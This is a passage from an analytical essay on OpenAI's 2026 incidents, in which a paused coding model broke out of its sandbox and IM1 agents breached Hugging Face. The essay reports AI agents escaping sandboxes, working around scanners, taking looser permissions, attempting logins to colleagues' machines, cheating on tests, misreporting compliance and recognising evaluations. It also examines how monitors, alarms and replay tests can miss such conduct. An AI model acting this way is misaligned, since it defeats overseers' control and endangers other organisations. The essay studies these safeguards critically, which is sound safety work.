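The model could also have remembered both instructions and chosen the wrong one. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification. The agents rarely denied the contradiction, but many decided that the tests took priority. Five models cheated in 88% of cases, and in none once the instructions made clear which requirement had priority. If this was the paused model's problem, a sentence telling it to ignore the contest's submission rules might have prevented the leak. But users can write such a sentence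 only for conflicts they foresee.

Neither explanation accounts for the hour the model spent getting out of the sandbox. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of arbitrary company rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of basic safety norms by only 6. Models tend to follow those norms without a reminder because they learned them in training. The Slack rule was an arbitrary local instruction, so a model could easily forget it, but a well-trained model should respect a security barrier even if it has forgotten every instruction from the start of the session. OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing the model's reasoning from that hour. If the reasoning mentions the Slack instruction, the model had not forgotten it.

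Mowshowitz is right about the private solutions. The model wrote that it was working around the scanner, so memory was not the problem. It needed to learn to stop at the barrier and ask.

In its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had sometimes accidentally rewarded its models for going out of bounds. One agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. This kind of probing became more common during part of one training run for IM1, the internal research model that drove the breach. OpenAI has not said whether the paused model learned from similar rewards. If it did, memory training would not have removed the cause. After the breach, OpenAI announced broader training against such behavior.

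### The danger of fitting the model to known failures

A test loses some of its value once a developer trains on it. Suppose OpenAI trained the model on hundreds of variations of the GitHub incident until it always posted to Slack. The model would get the same perfect score whether it had learned to respect its user's limits everywhere or had learned only that pull requests are dangerous, or that a speedrun with a blocked network is probably a test.

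Mowshowitz compared patching one problem after another to sitting on a time bomb. He also worried that further training could teach a misaligned model to hide its intentions. If such failures were frequent, he thought it might be right to discard the training run and start over, though he conceded that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar. The concern about hiding is serious because the paused model was open about its workaround. Training that punished it for writing down such plans could remove them from its reasoning before stopping the behavior, and OpenAI would lose an important warning sign.

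Developers usually check whether a model has learned more than its training cases with a held-out test, which they keep out of training and use only to check the result. The test should differ from the training cases in more than names and numbers. For a model trained on the GitHub incident, a moderately difficult test might give the agent a database it is allowed to read but not change. A harder one might have no technical barrier, only a colleague's request to wait for approval. A model that behaved well in both would probably have learned something general.

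Suppose a model breaks its limits in 40% of runs before training, on both the rebuilt incidents and held-out tests. After training, the rate on the rebuilt incidents is 4%. If the held-out rate has fallen to 6%, most of the improvement has carried over to new situations. If it is still 35%, the model has learned little beyond the known cases.

OpenAI uses held-out tests elsewhere. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported on attempts to talk the model into giving harmful help. For a fixed set of these tests, half the prompts came from an attacking AI model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This is easier than holding out real incidents, because an attacking model can quickly write new prompts, while a developer may see only a handful of serious failures and cannot train on any it reserves for testing.

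The system card also compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a kind of comparison that is missing for the paused model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI updated it to clarify which of the alignment tests it had built after training. OpenAI also cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Transformer, a publication about AI, noted that Astra can tell when it is being evaluated, which makes it hard to know whether a good result reflects safe behavior.

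OpenAI did not publish the paused model's violation rates from before or after the new training, either on the incident-derived tests or in real sessions. It also did not say whether it had held any of the incidents out of that training. An improvement could mean a drop from 50% to 5% or from 2% to 1%, and the remaining violation rate would be five times as high in the first case.

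## Monitoring whole sessions and stopping them

The new training made the paused model less likely to break its limits, but OpenAI did not claim that the model had stopped trying to break them. The other two safeguards apply when it does try. A monitor follows each session and can pause it, and a better display helps the user understand what happened and decide what to do next.

### How the monitor works

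OpenAI's four-sentence description of the monitor gives the order of events but few details. The GitHub incident is a convenient example for filling in the missing details.

The session begins with the user's instructions. As the trajectory grows, the monitor reviews it for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. In the GitHub incident, the constraint was the instruction to post results only to Slack, and the safety boundary was the sandbox.

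A single blocked connection is weak evidence of misbehavior, because ordinary programs often try to go online. But if the model spends twenty minutes trying one way out after another, that is strong evidence that it is deliberately trying to get around its restrictions. The monitor should then pause the session and alert the user, who can read the record and leave the session stopped. If the monitor flagged a routine software installation by mistake, the user can let the model continue.

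Stopping a session prevents harm only if the monitor acts in time. The model needed about an hour to get out of the sandbox, so a monitor that reviewed the session every ten minutes would have had several chances to stop it. The same monitor would be too late to stop a command that deletes a database in two seconds. OpenAI did not disclose how far its monitor lags behind the model. A pause also can't undo earlier actions. If it had come a minute after the upload, the contestants could still have read the code.

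OpenAI did not name the monitoring model either. A small model takes little compute to run for days but may not be able to interpret what a much stronger model is doing. A copy of the paused model would interpret the work better, but it might also treat a blocked connection as just another obstacle to work around.

The trajectory of a long session can outgrow the monitor's context window as well as the agent's. If the monitor works from a summary that omits the Slack instruction, a pull request looks like a normal end to a contest entry. Software could prevent this by giving the monitor the original instructions again at every review, as it could for the agent. It is not known whether OpenAI's software does this.

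### The difference from approving single actions

A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before it can do any damage. A trajectory monitor interrupts only when the steps together look suspicious, so it interrupts less often but may act too late to prevent damage.

Unlike a refusal alone, a pause also gives a failed attempt a consequence. Mowshowitz welcomed the new monitor for this reason, because a model that gets only one or a few attempts per session can no longer succeed just by continuing to try. He would have gone further and locked the model out permanently, as one would a person who keeps trying to get around a security system.

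According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check in the company's coding agent blocks risky actions and lets the agent look for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action. OpenAI has not said whether its system has such a limit. If a user can resume a paused session any number of times, the model could regain many of the attempts the pause was meant to prevent.

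Checks on single actions are still useful. Anthropic reported that Claude, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check stopped this and prompted the user to decide what to do. The case closely resembles the GitHub incident. The problem was detectable from one action because the destination was public.

### What the user can see

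OpenAI also improved users' ability to inspect long sessions, "view the actions taken, and monitor interventions". The last phrase probably means that users can see where the monitor intervened. OpenAI did not show the display or say what users could see before the change.

The display matters because an alert on the third day of a session may refer to a record of thousands of commands, and a user who cannot find the reason for the alert has to guess. A good display would show together the suspicious command, the rule it may have broken, and the earlier steps that led to it.

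It would also have to show what the agent actually did. In *Unfinished-Bench*, agents that had broken a rule often reported that they had complied, so a user who reads only the agent's summary could dismiss a correct alarm. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes checking such summaries against the raw action log, which software could do before the user sees either.

Users need the alert as well as the display because people start long sessions so that they can do something else in the meantime. The alert prompts them to look at the display, which then gives them useful information. In the incident with the private solutions, the user could have learned of the violation just by reading the model's comments, although OpenAI did not say whether the user did so at the time.

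Users can also check a session without waiting for an alert. They may notice a mistake that breaks no rule and so wouldn't be flagged by the monitor, such as two days of work on the wrong version of a program.

### How many alarms are real

OpenAI published no error rates for the monitor, but an example with invented numbers shows why its task is difficult. Suppose OpenAI's staff run 10,000 sessions, and the model commits a serious violation in 100 of them. The monitor catches 90% of these violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other sessions.

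| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious violation | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No serious violation | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All sessions | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms, or about 31%, are real. The monitor is right about 98% of the harmless sessions, but there are 99 of them for every session with a violation, so false alarms outnumber real ones. The share of alarms that are real is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of sessions with a violation, *c* is the share of violations the monitor catches and *f* is the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags.

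OpenAI wrote that the first version of its safeguards was "deliberately conservative" and that it had kept tuning them since. A conservative monitor raises alarms on weak evidence because its developer would rather interrupt harmless work than miss a violation. Suppose the first version caught 95 of the 100 violations but flagged 10% of the harmless sessions. It would raise 990 false alarms, and only about 9% of all its alarms would be real. Requiring stronger evidence might produce the monitor in the table, which raises 792 fewer false alarms but misses five more violations.

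OpenAI said its tuning was meant to reduce unnecessary interruptions "without weakening the safeguards". Simply demanding more evidence before each alarm would probably not achieve this, since it usually lets a few extra violations through. The monitor would have to become better at telling harmless sessions from harmful ones:

| Version (invented numbers) | Violations caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
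|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| Needs stronger evidence | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| Better at telling sessions apart | 95 | 198 | 32% |

The last two versions would feel almost the same to users, because users notice interruptions but not missed violations. Only the catch rate before and after the tuning would show which kind of improvement OpenAI made.

OpenAI could make the monitor more discriminating, for example by telling it which internal servers the model may use, or by having a slower, more careful model review each suspicion before anyone gets an alert. The system OpenAI introduced in August works in stages like this, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

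Very long sessions make a low false-alarm rate hard to achieve. The 2% in the example applies to a whole session. If the monitor reviewed a two-day session once an hour and raised a false alarm in 2% of its reviews, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.98^48, or about 62%, assuming the errors are independent. To keep the rate for the whole session at 2%, the monitor could raise a false alarm in only about 0.04% of its reviews. A monitor that is tolerable for one-hour tasks could therefore make a model almost unusable for tasks that take days.

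### Whether the user should judge the alarm

When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether to continue, and there is a good case for this. If the model opened a colleague's folder, the user may know that the colleague shared it that morning, while a security officer would have to ask around. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The right decision often depends on context, and the user usually has the most. The session also stays paused until the user responds, so if the user is asleep, work is delayed but the session does no further harm.

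The user's advantage shrinks over a long session, though. Users who have followed the work for an hour know what the model is doing, but after three days away they may know little more than their original request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who come to trust an automated system stop maintaining their own understanding of the task and then fail to notice when the system is wrong.

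The user also has a reason to let the session continue, because stopping it may waste days of computing and delay their project, while much of the harm from a breach would fall on other people in the company. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a good overseer needs to be rewarded for overseeing well. Engineers are normally rewarded for finishing the program. An employee who is using the model for something the company has forbidden is especially unsuited to decide whether to stop it.

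Fatigue is another concern, and a test of permission prompts found evidence of it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with Claude Code. Once in each session, it changed the text of a prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while the company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

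The comparison with the automated check warrants some caution because Anthropic published it to explain why it was making that check the default, and did not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the study. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, so mistakes would have had few consequences for them. But none of this explains why they became less careful as they saw more prompts.

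The same thing may happen over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, which would make some of the extra trust reasonable. The study did not measure code quality directly, but the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

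A user may see hundreds of permission prompts a day, nearly all for harmless commands, so they are a harsh comparison for OpenAI's monitor. In the invented example, an alarm interrupts only one session in 35 and almost a third of the alarms are real, which gives a user more reason to take them seriously. *Oversight Has a Capacity* makes this argument with two imaginary guards, one that refers five actions a day to a human and one that refers five hundred. The second produces more oversight but a worse result, because every referral uses some of the reviewer's attention. This conclusion comes from modeling, not from observing people, but Anthropic's usage data suggest the same thing. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of the requests to run a single action. Some of those users probably just wanted a different plan, but they must have read the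 one they rejected.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a warning can do. In the experiment, 36 programmers built small programs with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible test failure. Other mistakes passed the tests provided, and the programmers fixed only 28 of these 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

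A warning had little lasting effect. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after one with a visible failure, the programmers fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When they did one faultless task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an alert can get a user to examine the current session without making them more watchful the following week. OpenAI therefore cannot count on users to find much of what the monitor misses.

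Careful checking also takes time. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. An engineer with a stalled project has an incentive to be quick. Feedback might help, since the programmers fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier programs had performed, though practice may account for part of that gain. OpenAI could similarly tell users later whether they had been right to continue.

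A more basic problem is that the monitor looks for violations of both the user's instructions and the sandbox, but the user has authority over only the instructions. The user who said "post only to Slack" can change that instruction, but the sandbox protects the whole company, so an engineer should not be able to waive it alone. According to OpenAI's July description, the user decides in both cases. OpenAI does not say there whether a safety team also received the alarms or could overrule a user who chose to continue.

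It would be better to let users resolve alarms about their own instructions and to send alarms about security boundaries to someone with no stake in the task. This would take longer, because that person would have to learn what the session was for, but the delay seems acceptable for the few cases in which a model may be breaking out of its sandbox. OpenAI took a step toward this in August, when it began paging its safety, security and research teams about likely violations of critical boundaries.

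### How the four safeguards fit together

OpenAI called the new arrangement defense in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that one failure does not cause harm. Each of the four can deal with failures that another would miss:

| Safeguard | What it could catch or prevent | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests built from incidents | A model that still breaks its limits in situations like the known ones, before staff receive it | A new kind of failure |
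| Further training | An instruction that the model would otherwise forget late in a session | A violation in a situation unlike those in training |
| Session monitor | Harmless-looking steps that lead to a forbidden result | A harmful action that is over before the monitor reviews it |
| Session display and user control | A false alarm, or a mistake that breaks no rule | Anything the user does not examine or does not understand |

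These four add to older protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists sandboxing and safeguards that block actions alongside alignment and monitoring. The sandbox gives the monitor time to work. If the paused model had been able to reach GitHub at once, it would not have spent an hour on failed attempts that a monitor could detect.

Independent safeguards work well together because their failure rates multiply. If training prevents 90% of violations and the monitor stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. The four safeguards are less independent than this calculation assumes.

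After the monitor raises an alarm, the session stays stopped only if the user agrees that something is wrong, so the monitor and the user are not two separate barriers. In the invented example, the monitor catches 90 of 100 violations. If users wrongly dismiss a fifth of these real alarms, the two together stop only 72 violations. If users were as careless as Anthropic's testers, the total would be about 12. Letting users decide makes false alarms less disruptive, but it can only lower the number of violations that the monitor's alarms stop. Users add protection only when they notice something the monitor missed.

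Better training can also make alarms less believable. Suppose further training reduces serious violations from 100 to 10 in 10,000 sessions and the monitor stays the same. The monitor now raises 9 real alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 4% are real. The company is much safer overall, but a user who has learned that most alarms are false may well dismiss a real one. OpenAI would have to keep improving the monitor to keep its alarms credible.

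The layers may also miss the same violations. OpenAI built the tests from failures it had seen, and it later checked the monitor by replaying environments in which the model had misbehaved. If those failures also guided the monitor's design, an unfamiliar kind of violation could get past both. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not explained how it would catch behavior it did not anticipate. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory might catch such behavior, because it can compare what the model is doing with what the user asked for, without a list of known tricks. But OpenAI published no test of the monitor on new kinds of failures.

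The layers can also strengthen one another. In its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called alignment the primary way to prevent misaligned behavior and described monitoring as an additional layer that also shows where alignment needs work. An alarm in July could have helped in the same way, by giving OpenAI another incident to build a test from. But if a user dismisses a real violation and no one else sees the record, the model finishes what it was doing and OpenAI's researchers never learn that their training failed.

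## The replay test, the return to limited use and the public report

Before giving staff the model back, OpenAI ran a replay test of the new safeguards. It rebuilt "a small set" of environments from internal use where the model had misbehaved, then ran the model in them again with the safeguards on. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and it rated everything they missed as low-severity. It then decided to allow staff limited access again.

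The test makes sense because a monitor can be shown to catch violations only when a model commits them, which may be rare in ordinary sessions. Replaying situations known to cause problems gives the monitor more to catch, and the environments come from real use inside the company. But "considerably more" is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not say what it compared the result with. If the old safeguards had failed in most of the chosen sessions, they would score near zero on them, and even a mediocre monitor would do better. A fairer comparison would run the old and new safeguards on the same recorded sessions and count the violations each one flagged in time.

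### The misses OpenAI rated as low-severity

OpenAI described three of the misses. In one, the model needed a command-line tool and started a second coding session with looser permissions than the job required. In another, after a resource disappeared, the model began exploring other machines. Without a good reason, it logged in to some that belonged to the same user and tried and failed to log in to some that belonged to other employees. In the third, the model's commands kept hanging, and it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and never ran.

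OpenAI reported no damage from any of the three, so all are clearly minor if severity means the harm done. They differ in the harm they could have caused. The order to stop every process could have destroyed unsaved work, perhaps days of it, but only on one machine. The loose permissions did no damage by themselves, but they removed a barrier that might have stopped a later mistake. Something other than the new monitor stopped the attempted logins. These are the hardest to call minor, because a successful login would have given the model access to whatever code and data were in a colleague's environment.

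OpenAI did not say which meaning it used or who made the ratings. Mowshowitz thought the incidents still looked "not so great" and pointed out that a timeout had limited the damage in one of them.

The GitHub leak shows why possible harm is a better measure than harm done. The leak would also have ranked near the bottom of a scale based on harm done, but it helped bring about the pause because something more valuable could have got out the same way. OpenAI should likewise rate a failed login to a colleague's machine by what would have happened if it had succeeded.

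### Rebuilding the environments

OpenAI warned in a footnote that the model might not attempt the same misaligned action in every replay, because its behavior is partly random and the rebuilt environments were imperfect copies.

Because of this randomness, the model will behave well in some replays, and those replays can't show whether the monitor catches misbehavior. The randomness also makes a drop in misbehavior easy to misread. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fifth of its runs in each of 100 environments. Running it once in each environment produces about 20 incidents. If the developer then reruns only those 20 environments, without changing anything, the model will misbehave in only about 4. The developer could easily mistake this for an improvement, although the drop comes entirely from selecting environments where the model had just misbehaved.

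OpenAI had already studied the problem of imperfect copies on a much larger scale. A month earlier, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) described a replay of about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 as an agent. The researchers used these sessions to predict how coding agents based on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. They could not let the new model act on live systems, because it might cause the harm they wanted to predict, so another AI model simulated the tools and wrote a plausible result for each command.

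To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it had stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. After that, the model picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI reported no check of this kind for the July replay.

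Small differences between a simulated environment and the real one can make predictions much less accurate. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4's use as a chatbot, it predicted that the model would use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, most of this error came from differences between the two environments. If they had matched perfectly, the largest error for any type of misbehavior would have been a factor of about 2.5.

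According to the same paper, unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. Two of the three published misses began with such failures, one a missing resource and the other hanging commands. A rebuilt environment in which everything works would therefore give the model fewer occasions to misbehave than real use does. But the resource in the July replay may have been missing only because OpenAI's copy of the environment was incomplete, in which case the test provoked behavior that the original environment would not have.

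### What a small number of clean runs can show

OpenAI did not say how many environments it replayed, how often it ran each one, or how many misaligned actions the safeguards caught and missed. Readers need these numbers to judge how reassuring the absence of serious misses is.

As with the incident-derived tests, a clean result rules out only rates above a certain limit. For *n* independent runs without a serious miss, that limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the rate at which an all-clean result would have a 5% chance. The last column applies that rate to 500 later sessions of the same kind:

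| Runs without a serious miss | Highest compatible rate of serious misses | Serious misses at that rate in 500 similar sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 129 |
| 20 | 14% | 70 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 29 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 7 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. Ordinary sessions should also produce fewer serious misses than the table suggests, because OpenAI chose environments where it knew the model might misbehave. Even so, 20 clean runs would be weak evidence for returning a model to use after it had broken out of its sandbox once.

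The upper bound on the monitor's miss rate is even looser, because only runs in which the model attempts something serious test the monitor. If the model made such an attempt in 10 of 20 runs and the monitor caught all 10, it could still be missing up to 26% of serious attempts.

Repeating the same few environments doesn't solve this. Ten runs in each of 20 environments make 200 runs, but they mostly measure how the safeguards perform in those 20 environments. Suppose the monitor can't detect a kind of violation that arises in one environment in ten. The chance that a random selection of 20 environments includes none where that violation arises is 0.9^20, or about 12%, however many times the developer runs each one.

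OpenAI did not choose the replayed incidents at random, and if it had also used them to design the monitor, a good result was partly guaranteed. Holding out some cases would have helped, as it does in training. OpenAI could have designed the monitor around the earlier incidents and saved the later ones for the replay. It could also have asked staff who had not worked on the monitor to invent tasks that gave the model new opportunities to misbehave.

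A later OpenAI test has a similar weakness. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had used what it learned from investigating the breach to make a monitor better at spotting the behavior involved. It also reported that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. But a monitor ought to catch an incident that its designers have already studied, so the result is weaker evidence about whether it would catch the next breach.

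### Catching attempts and making fewer of them

Safeguards can reduce harm by catching more of a model's misaligned actions, and training can reduce it by making the model attempt fewer. Suppose a model attempts 100 serious misaligned actions in 10,000 sessions and the monitor catches half of them. The developer could reduce the number that get through from 50 to 5 by improving the monitor until it catches 95, or by retraining the model until it makes only 10 attempts, of which the same monitor catches half.

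The two results look the same until the monitor gets weaker. If a later version of the model learns what the monitor misses and the catch rate falls back to half, the model that still makes 100 attempts gets 50 past the monitor, while the retrained model still gets 5 past it.

The replay test measured how well the safeguards caught misaligned actions. OpenAI described it as a way "to evaluate the new monitoring system" and reported what the safeguards caught, but not how many misaligned actions the model attempted before and after the new training. OpenAI also did not say whether it replayed the original model or the retrained one. A test of the original model could not show whether training helped. If OpenAI used the retrained model, training had not stopped the misaligned actions, since the safeguards still caught some and missed others.

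To measure the change in attempts, OpenAI would have to run the old and new versions of the model equally often in the same isolated environments, with a monitor that records violations without interrupting the model.

### Back in limited use

OpenAI concluded that it could restore "limited internal access to models with long-horizon capabilities". The plural suggests that the decision covered a class of models, not only the paused one. The company did not say how many employees got access, what they could use the model for, or who approved the restart. It also published no standard that the model had to meet first. In its August account of the breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can "stop a run or approve restarting it", so its earlier rules probably left some doubt about this.

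The replay would have been more convincing if OpenAI had decided beforehand how many serious attempts the test had to include and how many misses it would accept. Without such a commitment, a company can decide after seeing the misses that they are tolerable. That judgment may be honest, but the people making it wanted to use the model again.

By 20 July, staff had been using the model again for several weeks, and OpenAI wrote that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in that time. This is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because it comes from real work. But OpenAI did not give the number of sessions or define "serious". Mowshowitz noted that the wording implies there were probably circumventions OpenAI considered less serious.

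OpenAI's statement also covers only "observed" violations, so if the company relied mainly on its monitor to find them, any that the monitor missed would not be counted. OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that such monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Staff could check for missed violations by reading a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. If they read 200 and found no serious violation, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of the unflagged sessions contained one, assuming they would recognize a violation. OpenAI did not mention such an audit.

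### The argument over resuming

OpenAI justified its approach as iterative deployment, which means giving a model to a few users first, fixing what goes wrong and then expanding access. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, wrote that some failures inevitably appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. If so, a developer can't find every fault by testing longer and has to let someone use the model to find the rest.

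The paused model fits this part of the argument because limited use exposed what the old tests had missed. The case also supports resuming use only if the repairs addressed the fault itself, rather than just its known effects.

OpenAI had used similar reasoning before. Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative* quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system". Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, objected to the statement in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), he thought it encouraged OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

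Brundage was discussing public releases, but his worry about the burden of proof also applies to the July decision. The published case for resuming rests largely on OpenAI having seen no serious failures, first in a small test and then in a few weeks of limited use. That is enough if the company needed evidence of danger to keep the model offline, but much less persuasive if, after the breakout, it needed evidence of safety to bring the model back. Limited internal use justifies a lower bar than a public release because fewer people depend on the model and OpenAI can withdraw it at once. But the model works next to OpenAI's most sensitive systems, so the bar should not be very low.

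Two OpenAI employees defended the company's handling of the episode. Dean W. Ball wrote that the answer to such problems was "neither alarmism nor complacency" and recommended careful measurement, an engineering mentality and transparency. Mowshowitz replied that some alarm was still warranted. Ball's advice is sensible, but by that standard the July report should have included how many attempts the model made and how many the monitor missed.

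The researcher known as roon thought the pause boded "quite well for safety". It shows that the company would give up something useful when it saw a problem, at least for a few weeks, but not that the problem was solved when access returned. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, which calls roon an "extremely-unofficial company representative", says he seemed spooked after the breach that OpenAI disclosed the next day.

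Mowshowitz argued against resuming use of the model. He wrote that OpenAI was mostly catching attempts at misaligned actions and helping the model remember its instructions, while the motive to try remained. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely made such attempts. In his view, the company had put a "severely misaligned" model back to work. He asked readers to imagine hearing in 2016 that an AI constantly tried to escape its sandboxes and that its developer considered this acceptable because monitors caught the severe cases. He implied that most people would have wanted a firm limit somewhere before that point.

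He objected to monitoring only as a medium- or long-term solution for a model that keeps trying to get around its limits. He argued that iterative deployment works if each failure leads the developer to the underlying problem.

A day later, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz wrote that developers need to fix the training that produces this behavior and that nobody knows how. If he is right, his position has a problem, because waiting for a real fix would have kept the model offline indefinitely while OpenAI's staff went on using other models that have the same fault to some degree. He cited results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat on 7.8% of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.6%. The paused model was more dangerous mainly because its attempts succeeded more often.

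This makes a short period of limited, closely monitored use defensible even if Mowshowitz is right about the motive. Users can produce evidence that no laboratory test would, and a monitor that can pause a session reduces the harm from each failure. But the defense depends on what OpenAI does with that evidence. Iterative deployment is working if attempts become rarer from one version to the next. If they stay as common and only the catch rate improves, OpenAI depends more on its monitor with each version, while the models get better at finding what it misses.

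### How people received the report

OpenAI published its report without promoting it on its official social media account. According to Mowshowitz, the company worried that people would see the post as self-promotional hype, since a story about a model getting around its sandbox also makes the model look capable. He found it crazy that a company should have to worry about this, but thought the decision was reasonable. He also called the post "one hell of a candid report", but thought it conveyed no sense of how grave the situation was.

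Jack Clark of Anthropic, a competitor, also praised OpenAI for publishing problems from its internal deployments, apparently referring to the same report. He pointed out that companies have many reasons not to publish them. A developer that admits a model broke out of its sandbox invites bad press and awkward questions from regulators, which it could usually avoid by saying nothing.

The Hugging Face breach led readers to ask how much else companies do not disclose. Jim Babcock observed that OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the breach, because Hugging Face had detected it and gone to the authorities before OpenAI came forward. The disclosure therefore could not show whether OpenAI reports incidents because the public should know or because it has to. The 20 July report is better evidence that OpenAI is willing to disclose incidents, because although outsiders could see the pull request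 on GitHub, there is no sign that anyone had pressed OpenAI to explain how it got there.

OpenAI's investigators connected its models to the breach on 20 July, the day the report appeared. A report this detailed probably took more than a day to prepare, so the breach is unlikely to be why OpenAI wrote it, though it could have affected when the company published it. The report also came weeks after staff had regained access to the model, too late for anyone outside the company to question the replay test before OpenAI relied on it.

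Ryan Greenblatt expected that for every internal model that hacks another company, many hack services inside their own company, which developers are under less pressure to report. He thought this was true of all the major AI companies, and that when one of them disclosed a serious incident, there were probably many significant undisclosed ones across the industry. This is a guess, because he had no count of such incidents, and outsiders cannot make one while reporting is voluntary.

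## The Hugging Face breach and the second shutdown

On 16 July 2026, four days before OpenAI published its account of the paused model, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other organizations, including OpenAI. The next day, OpenAI asked whether the intruder had reached its data. By 20 July, OpenAI had evidence that its own agents had carried out the breach.

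According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool on the company's network flagged unusual account activity on 19 July, and staff traced it to a cybersecurity test. They found login credentials for Hugging Face in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face told them that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this was about a week after the attack.

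In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to turn that weakness into a working attack. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, and each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both limits, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, mostly to find out how the test was scored. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

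### Whether IM1 was the paused model

OpenAI attributed most of the attack to IM1. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate, reached the same conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimated that IM1 powered about 95% of the agents involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, powered the rest.

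IM1 resembles the paused model in that OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and only a few employees used it. But the dates suggest they were different models, or at least different versions. The paused model had already leaked its speedrun result by mid-May. OpenAI began the reinforcement learning for IM1 and several other research models "over the course of May and June". It also wrote that the IM1 agents in the July test had trained with access to an unauthorized message board, and the first message on that board dates from 12 May.

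OpenAI's plans for the models also seem to have differed. It never intended to release IM1, whereas Bubeck described the safety work on the paused model as preparation for a release. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since staff regained access to the paused model. Less than four weeks earlier, IM1 agents had helped take over one of OpenAI's internal services. If IM1 was the paused model, OpenAI's statement was true only if it referred to employees' sessions and excluded tests.

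The two models could still be closely related. OpenAI was retraining the paused model during the same weeks, and its technical report refers to a "family" of internal research models without listing the members. Gizmodo asked OpenAI how two of its vaguely described models were related and got no reply. No public source settles the matter. If the paused model belonged to IM1's family, employees lost access to it again in late July, weeks after getting it back.

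### The missed warnings

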